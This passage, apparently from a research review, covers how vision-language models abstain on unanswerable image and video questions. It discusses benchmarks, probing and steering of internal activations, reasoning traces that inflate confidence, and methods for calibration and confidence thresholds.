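|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 100.0% | 77.2% |
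| Three closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 68.4% |

A high score on explicitly judging whether a question can be answered is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. Software that first asked the closed models for this judgement, and let them answer only after a "yes", would also block nearly a third of the answerable questions.

### Physics videos with the outcome hidden

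Video allows a more controlled comparison. For *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) used a physics simulator to make 1,404 matched pairs. The control video in each pair shows everything needed to answer the question. In 202 pairs, the other video has an opaque wall that hides the outcome. In 500 pairs, the other video stops before a chaotic process, such as a tumbling die, has settled. The remaining 702 pairs reuse the control video with a question that can't be answered from it.

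The benchmark's combined score is

$$\text{accuracy on controls} \times \max(0,\ \text{correct abstention} - \text{false abstention})$$

A model that gets 70% of the controls right, abstains on 40% of the unanswerable items, and abstains on 5% of the controls scores $0.7 \times (0.40 - 0.05) = 0.245$. A model that always abstains or never abstains scores zero.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of 16 models, 0.292, when the prompt did not mention abstention. GPT-5 Pro was more accurate on the controls (72% against 63%) but abstained on only 18% of the unanswerable items, against 49% for Gemini, and scored 0.126. Instructing models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient raised the best score to 0.568. False abstention stayed at or below 5.5% for 13 of the 16 models, so most became more selective as well as more cautious.

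Pramono and colleagues found that models detected impossible questions about four times as often as missing visual evidence. In the chaotic scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 54.6% of the impossible questions but only 6.5% of the videos that stopped early. However, some of the impossible questions were absurd, such as one about the weight of a colour. In the scenes used for the wall test, the altered questions were about details that the full video doesn't show, and Gemini's abstention rates were much closer, at 17.0% and 11.0%. Much of the gap may depend on how obvious the problem is, rather than whether it is in the text or the images.

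Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention rate by 4 to 13 percentage points on each part of the benchmark but lowered Qwen3-VL's overall rate. Doubt appeared in Qwen's traces for 24% of the unsupported answers that the researchers examined, the highest rate of any model, so it sometimes detected a problem and still answered, as text models do.

### From "decodable" to "the model knows"

Both studies conclude that models internally recognise missing evidence but fail to express it. The argument has three premises:

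1. A probe can separate answerable from unanswerable items using the model's activations.
2. The model therefore represents whether it has enough evidence.
3. It answers anyway, so the fault lies in turning that knowledge into words.

The second premise may not follow from the first. Activations carry a great deal of information about an image, and a probe that detected a wall or an unfinished scene would separate many of the TRAPSBench pairs. The network could encode the wall without encoding that it makes the answer uncertain.

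Transfer tests partly address this objection. Pramono and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations for videos with and without a wall. The probe then separated good from impossible questions about the chaotic scenes with an AUROC of 0.91, even though both kinds of question were paired with the same video, which had no added wall. Restricting the probes to items the model had answered wrongly made little difference on average.

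Other transfers were much weaker, down to 0.57 between the two sets of unanswerable questions. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test labels to choose the best of 37 layers for each one. A general signal that something about the input is odd could also transfer this way.

The researchers used steering to test whether Qwen3-VL-8B can use the signal. They computed a direction from unanswerable and control items, then added it while the model processed other control videos, which were answerable. Abstention on these videos rose from 11% to 54% with the prompt that invited "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% with the ordinary prompt. Subtracting the direction on unanswerable items lowered abstention from 67% to 32% with the inviting prompt and from 10% to 4% with the ordinary one.

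The direction can therefore influence abstention. Pramono and colleagues suggest that the ordinary prompt blocks the signal from affecting the output. But the model may not treat this internal state as a reason to decline unless the prompt makes it one, in which case "knows but can't say" is too strong. The prompt's effect also varies between models. In LLaVA-Video-7B, adding the direction raised abstention to about 50% with either prompt.

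He and Chen's results support a modest version of the claim. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a direction computed from explicit judgements separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90, even when the prompt didn't ask for a judgement. Together with the yes/no results, this suggests that the model contains usable information about answerability before it is asked for a judgement.

That information seems to be specific to certain kinds of missing evidence. Rep2Act, He and Chen's remedy, trains a model to choose between answering and abstaining before it writes a response. On VAD-R, it raised the share of correct choices from 56.7% to 86.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The share rose only from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA. If the information were general, the improvement should have transferred better.

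### Confidence after a written trace

A trace can also make a model's answer look more certain than the picture justifies. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured how well different signals rank right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images:

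| | Accuracy | Answer probability | Agreement between ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Version trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.767 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate but made its answer probability less informative about whether the answer was right, because, as in text, the trace has already settled the answer by the time the model gives it. In one example, the correct length was 2 inches and the model answered 3 with or without reasoning, but it was much more confident after reasoning. On MathVista, the answer's probability rose at about the same rate during the trace whether the final answer was right or wrong.

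Welch and colleagues tested this explanation on OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge. They masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning traces and recomputed the answer's probability. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, masking the answer raised the score less, from 0.115 to 0.200.

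Welch and colleagues also had the model reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation, with its earlier traces and answers still in the input. On 200 MathVista questions, the answer's probability was close to 1 from the second round onwards. They attribute this to the model repeating itself, not to greater accuracy. A user who asks the model to look again in the same conversation therefore learns little if it repeats its answer with more confidence.

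None of this isolates the role of the image, because the same mechanism also works in text. Agreement between samples isn't always a reliable substitute. On a test of recognising pet breeds, its score fell from 0.525 without reasoning to 0.264 with it. When the model didn't reason, the answer's probability scored higher than both, at 0.710, and accuracy was also slightly higher.

### Scoring perception and calibration separately

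A model can misread an image, or read it correctly and be too confident in the conclusion it draws. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) trains a model to write a perception step that describes the image, a calibration step that judges whether the description supports a conclusion, and then a response. A small second model scores each step.

In one training example, a response describes clear baseball uniforms as blurred and then declines to name the team. The perception step counts as wrong, but the calibration step counts as right because declining would be appropriate if the uniforms were blurred. A score for the response alone would not show which step was wrong.

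The baseline for separate scoring was a reward model that received the same traces but scored only the outcome. The main test used 931 image-and-question pairs that three frontier models all labelled ambiguous. Qwen 3.5 2B correctly declined to answer because of the ambiguity 48.7% of the time before training, 48.3% after outcome scoring and 61.6% after separate scoring. On clear images, the two trained versions were about equally accurate.

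The measured effect was very different under a second grading scheme. Abstention on ambiguous images rose from 21.8% to 72.5% with outcome scoring and to 91.1% with separate scoring. False abstention on clear, safe images rose from 0.3% to 11.7% with outcome scoring and to 4.8% with separate scoring. Outcome scoring therefore produced no gain under the first scheme and a gain of 51 percentage points under the second, although GPT-5.4 was the judge in both. Separate scoring did better under both schemes, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Reddy and colleagues also ran the training only once per model and did not have people check the ambiguity labels.

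VL-Calibration (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026), a related method, trains visual confidence partly on how much masking the image changes the model's output probabilities. In the café example, masking the photo would hardly change the probability of "a knife", which would suggest that the answer depended little on the picture. The method attaches a confidence score to every answer but doesn't teach the model to decline to answer.

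### Steering and thresholds

Hasanov and colleagues' *Dr. No* uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions associated with correct abstention and with correct answering. Without changing the model's weights, it then strengthens the first and weakens the second while the model reads the prompt. On UNK-VQA, LLaVA's correct abstention rose from 33.2% to 50.3%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two rose from 35.2% to 38.7%. Steering without the autoencoder reached 38.2%, so the autoencoder added little.

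How much steering helped depended on what was wrong with the question. On MM-UPD, a pair counts as correct only if the model answers the solvable version and declines the unsolvable one. When the image didn't fit the question, steering raised this score from 53.4% to 57.6%, the best result of the methods tested. When the correct option was missing, steering reached only 30.2%, while a threshold on token probability reached 41.3%. A low probability for every option is probably a more direct sign that the correct one is missing.

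Explicit confidence thresholds can also reduce errors in video question answering, but the model answers fewer questions. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer 300 multiple-choice questions and state its confidence. Raising the threshold cut the error rate among answered questions from 23.6% to 9.4%, while coverage fell from 98.7% to 63.7%. The higher threshold excluded about 105 more answers, roughly half of them correct.

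Ortiz then reduced the evidence from up to 18 frames per video to 6. Median confidence stayed at 0.9, which Ortiz takes as proof that the model doesn't know when it lacks evidence. But at the same threshold, coverage fell to 53.7% while the error rate stayed at about 9%, as it should with a useful threshold. A third of the questions were descriptive and may be answerable from a single frame, so there was no reason for confidence in those to fall. A better test would check whether confidence dropped on the questions that the model got wrong only with fewer frames.

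### Finding the source of the doubt

A user can't tell from a confidence score whether to retake the photo or reword the question. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted photographs and questions from blind users by whether the problem lay in the image, the text or the fit between them. Semantic entropy from Gemini 3.8 Flash separated these from clean items with AUROCs of 0.81 for image problems, 0.83 for text problems and 0.75 for poor fit. BICR, a method designed for vision-language models, reached 0.90 on image problems and 0.89 on text problems with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only 0.54 on poor fit. Answer length may explain part of some methods' success, and changes in their scores only weakly tracked the false answers that appeared when the researchers degraded an input.

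In embodied question answering, a robot or simulated agent moves through a space to find the answer, so it can sometimes obtain the missing evidence itself. It could walk round the wall in a TRAPSBench scene or lift the menu card in the café. If a die is still tumbling, the agent needs to wait, because a better viewpoint won't show the result. An evaluation that allows only an answer or an abstention would give no credit for moving or waiting. One that rewards every extra look would encourage the agent to keep searching when the first view was enough.
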